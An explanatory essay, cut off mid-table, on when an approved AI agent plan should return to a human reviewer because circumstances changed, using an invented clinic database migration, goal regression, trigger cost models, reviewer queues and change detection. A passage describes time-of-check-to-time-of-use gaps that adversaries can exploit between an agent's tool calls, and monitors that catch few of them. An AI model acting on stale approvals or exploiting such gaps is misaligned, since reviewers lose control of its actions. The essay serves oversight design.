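# When an approved AI plan should return to a human reviewer because the world has changed

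## What makes an approval go stale when the plan has not changed

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that uses software tools to do things such as run code, edit files, send messages and pay bills. Many organisations let an agent draft a plan but require a person to approve it before the agent acts. Seconds or days can pass between the approval and the action. An approval goes stale if it was sound when the person gave it but changes in the world leave it unjustified by the time the agent acts, even though the plan is the same. The practical problem is to decide which changes should send the plan back to a person and which ones the agent can ignore.

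### From proposal to action

Eric Drexler's open agency model is a useful general description of the arrangement. He contrasts it with the view that long dominated discussion of AI risk, in which a single agent forms its own plans, perhaps in secret, and carries them out itself. In an open agency, generative models answer a prompt with several different plans, and other systems criticise and compare the plans and help select one. Agents with bounded tasks, budgets and schedules then carry out the chosen plan in increments, while independent monitoring guides its revision. Drexler points out that one very capable model could in principle fill all of these roles.

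Drexler's argument is about safety in general. A plan that passes from one component to another must exist in some readable form outside the component that wrote it, so others can inspect it. He offers no experiment, and he grants that a single agent may do perfectly well at quick work such as driving or board games. His model fits long jobs better, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and these also leave time for the situation to change. He says monitoring should guide revision, but he gives no rule for which observations should reopen a plan that someone has already chosen.

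He also doesn't include a formal sign-off, though he writes of "human guidance" and "opportunities for oversight". An organisation that wants a sign-off has to put a person, the reviewer, between selection and action to approve or reject the plan. The executor is the program that carries out an approved plan. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher davidad, is a separate alignment proposal with a very similar name, which he marked as largely outdated in March 2024.

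According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*, a consumer assistant that the AI company Anthropic is trying out with early testers shows users exactly what it plans to do before it sends a message or makes a payment, and users must approve each purchase. A classifier, meaning a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, approves other actions. The payment probably follows the user's approval within moments, whereas a plan approved now for next Saturday leaves more time for circumstances to change.

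### An approval covers a plan in a situation

The steps in a plan rarely show on their own whether carrying them out is a good idea. Shutting down a server, copying its data and starting a new one is sensible at night in an empty building but foolish at ten in the morning. A reviewer's approval therefore rests on an approval basis: the facts the reviewer knew or assumed, the rules in force, and whatever authority the reviewer had. Much of this basis is usually not written down. The basis can change so that it no longer supports the approval while the plan's text stays identical, and software that compares the approved text with the text about to run will find no difference.

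In *After 'Allow'*, an opinion piece for enterprise architects, Muro describes an agent that prepares a $42,000 payment to a supplier. The invoice matches the order, the amount is within the delegated limit, and the policy check allows the payment. Three minutes later the supplier comes under fraud review, and two minutes after that the payment reaches the front of the queue. Nobody made a mistake at the start. For Muro, a change matters only if the earlier decision depended on the thing that changed, regardless of the size of the change. The supplier could replace its chief executive, move its headquarters and rebrand without weakening the case for paying this invoice, but a single database field changing from false to true could be enough to reopen the decision.

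Muro's case is invented and has no supporting data, but the test seems right. Under this test, a change is material if it removes the justification for the approval and harmless otherwise, even if it alters a recorded value.

In a slower invented case, an agent proposes on Thursday to move a clinic's appointment database to a new server on Saturday night. The reviewer approves the plan on four checkable conditions: a verified backup exists, the clinic is closed, the new server has 200 GB of free space, and no other software release is under way. Nobody edits the plan after that, but four things happen before Saturday night.

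- A colleague adds a note to the ticket that holds the plan. The note has no bearing on the move, and the approval is as good as before.
- Free space on the new server falls from 400 GB to 250 GB. This bears directly on the plan, since a full disk would stop the copy halfway, but 250 is still more than 200. The change is harmless.
- The clinic decides to open on Saturday night. Receptionists would now lose the appointment book with patients standing at the desk, and the case for moving it that night is gone. The change is material. If the executor goes ahead, it acts on a stale approval.
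- A storm warning makes a power cut likely. Here reasonable people could disagree. With a generator in the building the warning may not matter; without one, a cut in the middle of the copy could leave the clinic with no working database on Monday. The reviewer never listed the weather, most likely because on Thursday it did not seem worth a thought. All four conditions still hold.

An approval goes stale when its justification held at the time it was given but no longer holds when the executor acts. If the backup never worked, the approval was unsound from the start rather than stale, though a check on Saturday would still catch the fault. If the clinic reverses its decision on Saturday morning, the approval is good again by the time the move begins.

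### Time of check and time of use

Computer security engineers have long called the underlying fault time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition and then acts as if it still holds, but something has changed in between. In a typical attack, a program verifies that a file is safe to open, and the attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied the idea to AI agents. If an agent reads a calendar in one step and books a meeting in the next, an adversary or an ordinary outside process can change the calendar between the two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong reviewed by hand 66 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test environment with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something that an earlier step had read and that could have changed since. This is a count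 of opportunities and doesn't measure how often a real inbox or calendar changes at the wrong moment. They had also already excluded tasks with a single tool call, so the high share is not very surprising.

Lilienthal and Hong also tested remedies. Fusing the check and the action into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds in the messaging environment. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools did much worse, catching 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences among the benchmark's reference solutions and only 14 per cent among those the agent planned itself. Lilienthal and Hong attribute this to the monitor's inputs, which were descriptions of the tools alone, without the user's request or the agent's plan. Whether an earlier reading matters depends on how the plan later uses it, and tool descriptions don't include that information.

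Human approval has the same fault, with a longer delay. The reviewer checks the plan on Thursday, and the executor relies on the result on Saturday. Checking and acting at the same time doesn't help, because the clinic asked on Thursday so that the reviewer could be asleep on Saturday night.

Databases offer a better model for a gap of this kind. In a common method called optimistic concurrency control, a transaction (a group of reads and writes that must succeed or fail together) reads data without locking it and prepares its changes privately. Before committing those changes, or making them permanent, the database checks whether anyone has altered the data since the transaction read it. If nobody has, the changes go through. Otherwise, the database discards them and the program starts again from fresh values. The alternative is to lock the data so that nobody else can alter it until the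 transaction has finished. A clinic could perhaps lock its opening hours from Thursday to Saturday, but it can't keep the weather from changing.

For the clinic, validation at commit would mean checking the four conditions again on Saturday night, just before the move begins. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for a related practice, in which a system should authorise each action when the agent calls a tool instead of relying on broad trust from the start of the job. They acknowledge that this is an old principle, which security engineers call complete mediation.

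The database analogy has limits. In its plain form, the method treats any changed reading as a conflict, so the fall from 400 GB to 250 GB would invalidate the approval just as the clinic's opening would. This is tolerable for a database because retrying usually takes little machine time, but a new approval takes a person's attention, possibly at midnight. The database also has an exact record of what the transaction read, but there is no such record of what a reviewer relied on, including the calm weather this reviewer took for granted. Finally, a commit is over almost at once, while moving a database may take hours, and the clinic has to stay closed throughout. Muro makes a similar point about payments: a purchase order may only need to have been valid at the time of the decision, while company policy may require the fraud status to stay clear until the payment takes effect.

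### How long agents run without a person

The longer an agent works alone, the more the world can change in the meantime. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most direct field measurement of how long agents work alone. It timed each turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software work.

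Later publications point to longer runs, though they don't measure them the same way. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) gives a range of minutes or hours. It also reports that by June the company's heaviest internal users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, but that total combines many agents running in parallel, so it isn't the length of a single run. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from November, describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. An approval given in such an agent's first week could still be in use months later unless somebody gives it an end date.

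Running time is only part of the gap between approval and action. The clinic's agent may need an hour on Saturday night, but its approval is already two days old when it starts. For scheduled work like this, the wait will often matter more than the running time. Anthropic used its own model to classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls from outside customers, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. If that is roughly right, a check just before each irreversible step would prevent much of the harm from stale approvals and would rarely be needed.

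### Checking again and asking again

Software or a person can do such a check. In an automatic recheck, software tests the conditions: it reads the free space, looks up the clinic's opening hours, confirms the backup and searches for other releases. In a re-review, a human reviewer makes a fresh decision on the unchanged plan. The recheck takes very little effort and can run every minute, but it covers only the conditions somebody thought to write down. A re-review takes time and may hold up the work, but the reviewer can consider conditions nobody listed, such as a storm. The trigger is the rule or judgement that determines when a plan must be looked at again.

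A trigger can cause a needless alarm by firing on a harmless change, or a missed change by failing to fire on a material one. Suppose the clinic is choosing between two simple triggers. The first calls the reviewer whenever anything changes in the ticket, the server or the clinic's calendar. The second does so only when one of the four conditions fails.

| Event before Saturday night | Effect on the approval | Trigger on any recorded change | Trigger on the four conditions |
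|---|---|---|---|
| Note on the ticket | None | Needless alarm | Silent, correctly |
| Free space falls to 250 GB | Harmless | Needless alarm | Silent, correctly |
| Clinic decides to open | Material | Fires, correctly | Fires, correctly |
| Storm warning | Possibly material | Silent; a missed change if material | Silent; a missed change if material |

The second trigger does better on this small set, and developers have begun to run scripted tests of software that sorts changes in roughly this way. But the storm in the last row matters more than the score. The first trigger responds to every change in the records it covers. It sends the reviewer two needless alarms and still misses the storm, because none of those records contains a weather forecast. Greater sensitivity cannot make up for information the software doesn't monitor, and reviewers who get too many needless alarms may stop reading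 them carefully.

A condition stands in for the reviewer's judgement, and it can also be stricter or laxer than that judgement. Suppose the move needs 120 GB and free space falls to 190 GB. If the reviewer set the minimum above 190 GB, the recheck fails and the reviewer is called about a plan that would still work. If the reviewer set it at 100 GB, free space could fall to 110 GB, the recheck would pass, and the copy would fail halfway through the night.

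Sometimes a recheck returns no answer. On Saturday night, the clinic's calendar may be unreachable, leaving the software unable to tell whether the clinic is closed. Muro advises deciding beforehand, based on the stakes, whether the agent should then proceed, re-evaluate, hold, refuse or pass the question to a person, so that it does not improvise. For the clinic, holding seems right, since a week's delay would probably do little harm and a mistaken move could lose a night's appointments. This does not protect against the storm, because software can detect a missing answer only when someone has told it to run the check.

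## Working out from the plan which changes can matter

The clinic's reviewer wrote the four conditions by hand, and could have left one out or added one that the plan never uses. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI in which software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, can calculate such conditions from the plan itself. To do this, they need a model of each action that lists its preconditions (the facts that must hold before it can run) and its effects (the facts it makes true or false).

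### Regressing the clinic's plan

The calculation, called goal regression, works backwards from the goal. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) defines the regression of a statement through an action as the condition that holds before the action if and only if the statement holds after it. When the statement is a simple fact and the action makes it true, nothing has to hold beforehand. If the action makes the fact false, no starting condition can make it true afterwards. If the action does neither, the fact must already be true.

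If N is the set of facts that must hold after an action, the facts that must hold before it are (N − Add) ∪ Pre, where Add is the set of facts the action makes true and Pre is the set of its preconditions. This formula applies only if the action makes nothing in N false. The planner applies it to the last step, uses the result as N for the step before, and continues back through the plan.

Suppose the clinic's plan has three steps: copy the appointment database to the new server, switch the reception software to the new copy, and delete the old database. Copying requires the old database, 200 GB of free space, the clinic to be closed and no other release to be under way. Switching requires the new copy to be complete, the clinic to be closed and no other release to be under way. Deleting requires a verified backup. The goal is that the new copy is complete, the reception software uses it,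 and the old database is gone.

We work backward from the last step, starting with the goal as our list of conditions. At each step, we remove the conditions it achieves and add the ones it requires. Deleting the old copy achieves one part of the goal, so we remove that part and add the requirement that a backup exists. Switching over connects the software to the new copy, so we remove that condition and add the requirements that the clinic is closed and that there are no other releases. Copying produces the new copy, so we remove that condition and add the requirements that there is enough free space and that the old database exists.

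| Fact | Before copying | Before switching over | Before deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old database intact | Must hold | No longer matters | No longer matters |
| 200 GB free on the new server | Must hold | No longer matters | No longer matters |
| Clinic closed | Must hold | Must hold | No longer matters |
| No other release under way | Must hold | Must hold | No longer matters |
| Verified backup | Must hold | Must hold | Must hold |
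| New copy complete | Copying will supply it | Must hold | Must hold |
| Reception software on the new copy | Switching will supply it | Switching will supply it | Must hold |

Once copying is done, free space can fall to 5 GB without affecting any remaining step, so a trigger that still monitors it can only produce needless alarms. The backup, by contrast, appears in every column, although only the last step uses it. If it fails on Friday, the executor can report the problem then, a day before the deletion is due.

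The table uses the classical model's simplification that every action is instantaneous. If the clinic opens for an hour in the middle of the copying, both checks on opening hours pass, but the new copy may lack the appointments that patients made in that hour.

### Triangle tables and the ROSPlan filter

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) used this idea in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, which describes a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. Its planner, STRIPS, represented each action by a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. The researchers stored each finished plan in a triangle table, with one column per action. The top cell of a column holds the facts the action adds, and the cells below hold those that survive the later actions. An extra column on the left holds the facts from the starting situation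 that the plan relies on. For every step, one rectangular block of the table, called a kernel, contains the facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to work. Each column of the clinic's table lists the contents of one kernel.

PLANEX, the program that supervised the robot, started with the kernel for the goal and worked backward until it found one whose marked facts all held. It then carried out the matching action. It could therefore skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. If no kernel held, STRIPS made a new plan. In a scenario that Fikes and colleagues say is imaginary, the plan is for the robot to push a box under a window, but the robot finds another box already there and continues the plan with that one.

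This flexibility is less desirable once a human has approved the plan. If a colleague had already copied the clinic's database on Friday, PLANEX would go straight to switching over. The reviewer approved a plan in which the executor makes the copy on Saturday night, and might not accept a copy that lacks Saturday's bookings. Whether PLANEX would detect the missing bookings depends on how the model defines a complete copy.

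Fritz and McIlraith later showed that annotations of this kind amount to goal regression, and proved that a monitor built on them continues the plan exactly when some remaining part of it still leads to the goal. Within the model, such a trigger raises no needless alarms and misses no change that would stop the plan from reaching the goal. Any errors must come from a gap between the model and the world, or between the stated goal and what the reviewer wanted.

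ROSPlan, a planning framework for robots, uses a cruder list. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) explains that the software collects the preconditions of all the actions in the plan and keeps the static facts among them, along with the objects those facts mention. It filters new information against this list and alerts the planning system when anything on it is removed or altered. In one example, an underwater vehicle on an inspection mission discovers 215 seconds into its plan that two waypoints are not connected. The alert comes about three minutes before the vehicle was due to travel between them, at 401 seconds. It identifies the missing connection and the step that depends on it. A reviewer woken at midnight by the clinic's software would want the same information.

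The drawback is that the software builds the filter once, for the whole plan. As Fox and colleagues describe it, a connection the vehicle has already used would stay on the list, and losing it would set off a needless alarm. So would the clinic opening early on Sunday, after the switch-over. Regression avoids this by giving each step its own list.

### When a rejected option becomes the better one

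A plan can still work when a better one has become available. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planner that records why it made each choice and then monitors the facts behind those reasons. Some monitors cover the current plan, so if it involves landing a helicopter in Pittsburgh, fog there triggers one. Others cover the alternatives. If the planner ranked Washington higher but rejected it because of the weather, clear skies there trigger a monitor even though nothing affecting the Pittsburgh plan has changed.

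They also monitored sets of objects. A plan to load every package in Pittsburgh onto a truck becomes incomplete when another package arrives, although every fact the planner used is still true. An approval to "notify all affected patients" would become outdated in the same way if the clinic booked ten more.

Their system did all this during planning, which can take days for a large operation. In an artificial test with plans of up to 30 steps, they made a shorter route to the goal available partway through planning. The planner with monitors switched to it and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the change came later. In a related test, they removed a fact that the plan needed, and the planner without monitors produced faulty plans. These demonstrations were small, and Veloso and colleagues call them preliminary. They left open how the planner should decide whether a monitor that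 has fired justifies changing the plan, a question they considered particularly critical.

Fritz and McIlraith addressed part of this problem by checking whether the plan is still the best one. Their planner keeps the alternatives it considered and regresses the cost of each to a formula about the present situation. When something changes, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that mention the changed facts. In their example, a buyer plans to visit a nearby market with high prices instead of a distant one with low prices. If the order grows, the distant market may become cheaper overall, and recalculating two formulas shows whether it has. A price change at a market that appears in none of the formulas has no effect.

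They tested this on nine problems of that kind by systematically changing one fact at a time, either flipping a true-or-false value or multiplying a number by between 0.5 and 1.5. Of the 2,574 cases, the monitor confirmed that the plan was still the best in 1,785, and in 105 the plan no longer worked at all. In the other 684, the monitor triggered a new search, which in 340 cases found that the old plan was still the best. These false alarms arise because the monitor compares the plan with unfinished alternatives whose estimated costs are optimistic.

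The counts let us compare three triggers. Here a change is material if the plan is no longer the best one, which was true in 449 cases.

| Trigger | Alarms | Needless alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 2,574 | 2,125 | 0 |
| The plan no longer reaches the goal | 105 | 0 | 344 |
| The plan may no longer be the best | 789 | 340 | 0 |

Monitoring for the best plan removes 84 per cent of the needless alarms without missing anything, but that proportion depends on the artificial changes used in the tests. A real clinic or warehouse would have a different mix. Monitoring is also about 209 times faster on average than planning again, which matters more for robots playing football, the application that motivated the work, than for an agent that can wait two days.

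The choice between the last two triggers depends on why the reviewer approved the plan, which the plan itself doesn't show. Suppose the clinic's reviewer preferred Sunday morning but approved Saturday because the technician would be away on Sunday, and then the technician's trip is cancelled. If the reviewer chose Saturday as the best available time, that reason no longer holds. If Saturday only had to be good enough, the change is harmless and a call would waste the reviewer's time.

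### Which conditions are worth checking

So far the monitors have treated checking as free. Boutilier (2000), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, asks when a check is worth its cost. His example is a driver whose route includes a road that may become jammed. Learning about the jam just before the turning has the value

Pr(jam) × (value of the best detour from the turning − value of the trip after driving into the jam).

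The driver should check for a jam when the likely benefit outweighs the trouble of checking. An earlier check is worth adding only if early news makes a much better detour possible. Even then, the jam may clear before the driver reaches it.

The following figures for the clinic are invented. If there is a 4 per cent chance that it will open on Saturday night, postponing costs $500, and starting the move with patients in the building costs $5,000, a check just before the start is worth 0.04 × $4,500, or $180. A calendar lookup costs almost nothing, so the executor should make it. A further check on Friday is worthwhile if the clinic can still rebook the technician for free that day.

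Boutilier's full model also allows for unreliable reports and for decisions that depend on earlier checks, but it soon becomes too large to solve exactly. One three-step plan took 2.7 hours to solve, and he stopped the calculation for another after more than 21 hours. His approximation treats each precondition as if it were the only one that could fail, then combines the answers. On the plan he could also solve exactly, it took about six seconds. Its decisions came within 5 per cent of the best possible value on average, with a worst case of about 17 per cent for the simpler version. He also ran the approximation on a plan of 400 steps, but the comparison with exact answers covers only one small problem, so it is little evidence of how good the approximation is for long plans.

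The harder requirement is estimating how likely each precondition is to fail, how bad it would be to attempt the step anyway, and how good the fallback is at every step. The model also assumes that preconditions fail independently, but a storm could cut the clinic's power, keep the technician at home and take the backup offline on the same night. Boutilier says handling such linked failures is critical for many applications, but he leaves it to later work.

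### Conditions that follow from other facts

Software may have to infer that a clinic is closed, since databases rarely record this as a single entry. A rule might count the clinic as closed if no doctor is on the rota or if the building is locked. AI planning researchers call such rules axioms. Axioms complicate regression because the monitor has to trace the inferred fact back to recorded ones. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) offers approximate methods for doing this. The simplest keeps every recorded fact. A better one keeps only the facts that appear in the relevant rules, and a third then goes through those facts one by one and drops each one if the conclusion still holds without it.

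The resulting list is sufficient for the plan to work but may be stricter than necessary. Suppose the third method keeps the condition that the rota is empty and discards the condition that the building is locked. If someone then adds a doctor to the rota by mistake, the remaining condition fails even though the clinic is still closed because the building is locked. The approximation can therefore cause needless alarms, but it can't cause missed changes as long as the model is right. The third method also doesn't work where an action or a rule requires an inferred fact to be false.

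Little and Muise tested the methods on eight simulated planning domains, including lifts, mazes and electricity networks. For each problem they ran the plan 10,000 times, each time changing one recorded fact at a random step and checking whether the monitor could find a point from which to continue. The monitor could ignore an average of about 73 per cent of the recorded facts in the most favourable domain and none in the least favourable, which had very few recorded facts.

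Across the eight domains, the rate of continuing without a new plan ranged from 0.25 to 72 per cent on the smallest problem and from 0.2 to 48 per cent on the largest. The conclusion that the monitor avoided a new plan roughly half the time looks generous, since only two domains passed 50 per cent on the smallest problem and none did on the largest. The rates also don't separate cases where the monitor found nowhere to continue because the plan was really broken from needless alarms where the list was too strict.

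### What the model leaves out

Regression establishes that a plan still reaches its stated goal, which for the clinic is three facts about a database. Fikes and colleagues designed their tables to separate an action's important effects, which a later step or the goal needs, from its side effects. But a reviewer may care most about a side effect. Suppose copying the database will slow the building's network for an hour, and the reviewer accepted this because nobody would be using the phones. On Friday the clinic moves its out-of-hours phone line into the building. The plan will still move the database and every condition in the table still holds, but patients who ring on Saturday night may not get through.

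A plan can become unfair in the same way. Suppose the reviewer agreed to a Saturday night because the technician on duty had worked neither of the previous two weekends, but a rota swap then gives the job to someone who worked both. The executor can still carry out the plan because a technician is available, even though the reviewer's reason for agreeing no longer holds.

Sometimes a change removes the reason for the goal itself. Suppose the clinic is moving the database because the lease on the old server ends this month. If the supplier extends the lease by a year, the plan would still work, but there is little reason to carry it out now. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) proposes monitors for this kind of case. The agent works out which events may explain why the goal arose, so that it can watch the reasons for the goal as well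 as the requirements of the plan.

Plain regression misses the storm warning for a simpler reason. None of the three actions has the power supply as a precondition, so working backwards never reaches it. Adding "the power is on" as a precondition of the copying step would not help, because the power is on on Saturday evening and the condition passes. The warning makes a later failure more likely, but plain regression checks only whether facts hold now. Boutilier's model does use probabilities, but somebody would first have to list the power supply and connect its chance of failing to the forecast.

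*A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) starts from the premise that "no plan can cover all possible contingencies". Its monitors use temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things unfold over time, and can describe how both the system and its environment should behave. The clinic could use such a monitor to require that no weather warning be in force at any point during the move. This would catch the storm, but someone would have to think of the weather beforehand.

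### Recording the reviewer's reasons

If the reviewer's reasons are missing from the model, an obvious remedy is to ask the reviewer for them. Software has recorded the reasons for its own conclusions for decades. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) explains that a truth maintenance system stores a justification with each derived belief and withdraws the belief when the justification fails. Agents also hold assumptions, which have no such justification and persist until something removes them.

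One of their examples closely resembles a stale approval. A simulated fighter pilot counts the aircraft nearby, finds that its side is outnumbered, and chooses a defensive attack. An enemy plane then flees, which makes the sides equal. The old count stays in memory as an assumption, so the pilot continues the defensive attack even though its rules now call for an offensive one. Programmers could write a rule to cancel each assumption when its basis changes, but these pilots had more than 450 subtasks. Wray and Laird describe finding all the dependencies between levels as "tedious, costly, and often incomplete", and they prefer the agent's architecture to track the dependencies automatically.

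In *A Rationale-Driven Team Plan Representation for Autonomous Intra-Robot Replanning*, Cooksey and Veloso (2018) add the planner's rationale for choosing each action to plans for teams of robots. When something fails, a robot uses the rationale to select suitable ways of replanning. Here, as in the earlier work by Veloso and colleagues, the software that chose the actions also recorded the reasons. Human reviewers have to supply their own reasons, and none of these researchers tested whether people can do so reliably.

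Asking reviewers for their reasons would probably help with the ones they are aware of. The quiet phones and the technician's free weekends are easy to write down and easy for software to check. The reviewer could also say whether Saturday was the best option or just an acceptable one. That would determine which trigger to use if the technician's trip is cancelled.

It would help much less with the storm, because the reviewer never thought about the weather on Thursday. A broad reason, such as "reception must have a working database on Monday morning", might help somewhat. A person or a language model that saw the storm warning could connect it to that reason, but a program that only compares recorded values could not.

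Reasons also take time to write, and a busy reviewer may put "looks fine". It may work better to show the reviewer the list that regression produces and ask what else would change the decision. The clinic's reviewer would then not need to write about disk space or backups, and could spend the minute on the rota, the phones and perhaps the power supply.

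## Models and simulations of how sensitive a trigger should be

Even with a complete list of conditions and reasons, someone must still decide how readily the software should call a person. Boutilier's formula covers automatic checks, which use almost none of the clinic's resources. A re-review uses far more, and the reviewer may look at the problem and still miss it.

### When a re-review is worth its cost

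Suppose something has changed, and the executor can either go ahead or ask the reviewer. Write p for the probability that the change is material, d for the chance that the reviewer catches a material change, L for the loss that stopping the plan would then avoid, and c for the combined cost of the review and the delay. If the executor goes ahead, the expected avoidable loss is pL. If it asks, the organisation pays c whatever happens and still loses p(1 − d)L on average, because the reviewer misses some material changes. Asking is the cheaper choice when c + p(1 − d)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

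p × d × L > c.

Dividing by dL turns this into a threshold: call the reviewer when p is greater than c/(dL).

In the invented figures used earlier for the clinic, L is $4,500. Suppose a midnight call costs $60 and a rested reviewer catches 90 per cent of material changes. The threshold is $60/(0.9 × $4,500), or about 1.5 per cent. If the storm has a 3 per cent chance of making the move a mistake, with the same loss at stake, the software should call. If the reviewer has already taken six calls that night and catches only 40 per cent of material changes, the threshold rises to 3.3 per cent, and the same storm no longer justifies a call.

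The rule leaves out the chance that a reviewer will stop a plan that is still sound. If a reviewer wrongly postpones one good plan in twenty, and each postponement costs $500, the expected cost of the call rises by about $24. The rested reviewer is still worth calling, since the expected benefit is about $120 and the total cost is $84.

Computer scientists use the same kind of calculation to decide how long a program should reason before acting. *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) surveys methods for this, including one by Russell and Wefald in which an agent compares the expected value of further reasoning with the value of acting now. The paper also describes MYCIN, an early medical program that could not reach a decision until a 48-hour laboratory identification was complete, although a doctor often has to treat the patient sooner.

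In practice, p is hard to estimate because the clinic has no record of a hundred similar storms from which to derive the 3 per cent. The rule also treats each call separately, but every call leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next.

### A thousand changes a week

In a hypothetical organisation, agents carrying out approved plans encounter 1,000 changes a week, 10 of which are material. The organisation can choose between a sensitive trigger, which fires on 95 per cent of material changes and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and a strict trigger, which fires on 70 per cent of material changes and 1 per cent of harmless ones.

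| Average per week | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on the 10 material changes | 9.5 | 7 |
| Alarms on the 990 harmless changes | 99 | 9.9 |
| Cases for the reviewer | 108.5 | 16.9 |
| Share of cases that are material | 9% | 41% |
| Material changes stopped if the reviewer catches 95% | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Material changes stopped if the reviewer catches 60% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Ten out of eleven cases that the sensitive trigger sends to the reviewer are harmless, because harmless changes outnumber material ones by 99 to 1 and the trigger flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. If 100 of the 1,000 changes were material, the same trigger would send 185 cases, and just over half would be material. To judge a trigger, an organisation therefore needs to know both its error rates and how common material changes are among the changes it checks.

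If the reviewer never tires, the sensitive trigger stops about 2.4 more material changes a week but needs about 92 more reviews, or roughly 39 for each extra change it stops. At the clinic's $60 a review, stopping each extra change costs about $2,300, which is worth paying to avoid a $4,500 loss but not a $1,000 loss.

The comparison reverses if the extra work makes the reviewer careless enough. Suppose the reviewer catches 95 per cent of material changes at 17 cases a week but only 60 per cent at 108. The strict trigger then stops 6.7 material changes and the sensitive one 5.7, even though the sensitive one sends the reviewer more of them. The sensitive trigger stops more only if the overloaded reviewer still catches over 70 per cent. The fall to 60 per cent is an assumption, and only studies of real reviewers can show how far detection drops.

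Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more than it might seem. If the sensitive trigger still detected 95 per cent of material changes but fired on 1 per cent of harmless ones, it would send reviewers about 19 cases a week, half of them material. Regression is one way to remove needless alarms without reducing detection.

### How long the decision takes

Reviewers also need time. In the simplest textbook queue, one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, the cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, and the time each review takes varies at random too. The mean time from alarm to decision is then

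1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates in cases per day. A reviewer who can handle 20 cases a day has these results:

| Arrivals a day | Mean time to a decision | Average number of plans waiting or under review | Chance that a decision takes over a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2 days | 3 | 0.7% |
| 18 | 0.5 days | 9 | 14% |
| 19.5 | 2 days | 39 | 61% |

Going from 18 to 19.5 arrivals adds about 8 per cent to the reviewer's work and makes the average wait for a decision four times as long. The reviewer has very little slack at that point, so a busy morning creates a backlog that takes days to clear. At 20 or more arrivals, the queue keeps growing.

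The sensitive trigger produces 108.5 cases over a five-day week, or 21.7 a day, which is more than this reviewer can handle. The strict trigger produces 16.9 cases, or 3.4 a day. With the strict trigger, the average decision takes about half an hour of an eight-hour day, and nearly all of that time is spent on the review itself.

The effect of a delay depends on whether the executor waits for the decision. If it doesn't wait, an alarm about a plan due to run tomorrow is useless in the 61 per cent of cases where the decision comes after the plan has run. If it does wait, sound plans are held up along with bad ones, and their approvals become more out of date in the queue. How quickly this happens depends on how long approvals usually stay valid, which researchers have tried to estimate.

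Plans waiting for review can also create more work. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance per day of setting off another alarm, and the software files each alarm as a new case. If 18 fresh cases arrive a day, 40 waiting plans would add two more, bringing arrivals up to the review capacity of 20. With 19.5 fresh cases a day, only 10 waiting plans would be enough to reach capacity. Beyond that point, the queue tends to keep growing because more waiting plans set off more alarms. Combining all alarms about one plan into a single case would prevent this, and reviewing the plans with the nearest deadlines first would get more decisions in on time without extra staff.

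### When the evidence builds up slowly

One look at the clinic's calendar shows whether there is an opening on Saturday night, but other changes show up only gradually, in readings that vary anyway. Suppose software tests the network connection to the clinic's new server every ten minutes. Normally 5 per cent of the tests fail by chance, but with a damaged cable 20 per cent fail. One failed test is weak evidence of damage, so the software has to run more tests before it calls anyone, and any fault persists in the meantime.

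Statisticians call this quickest change detection. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013), an overview of the field, explains that a detector raises false alarms if it is too sensitive and responds late if it is not sensitive enough. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, devised by the statistician E. S. Page. After each reading, it compares the probability of that reading if the change has happened with its probability if it hasn't, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running score. With the damaged cable, a failed test is four times as likely as usual, so a failure adds ln 4, or 1.39. A passed test is slightly less likely than usual and subtracts 0.17. The score never goes below zero, and the software raises the alarm when it reaches a set limit. Starting from zero, two failures in a row bring the score to 2.8, and about 16 passes in a row then bring it back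 to zero.

A higher limit makes false alarms rarer and real alarms later. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out the exchange rate. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains, he measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs, and delay by the worst case over every moment at which the change could happen and every run of readings that could precede it. If γ is the average number of readings before a false alarm, then for large γ the shortest possible delay is about

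ln γ / D,

where D is the average evidence per reading after the change, in the same units as the score. For the damaged cable, D is 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.14. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) offers a simple way to see why the formula holds: the detector needs ln γ units of evidence before it can afford to stop, and each reading supplies D of them on average.

The formula gives these approximate delays for the cable, along with those for a worse fault that makes half the tests fail:

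| Average time before a false alarm | Delay if 20% of tests fail | Delay if 50% of tests fail |
|---|---|---|
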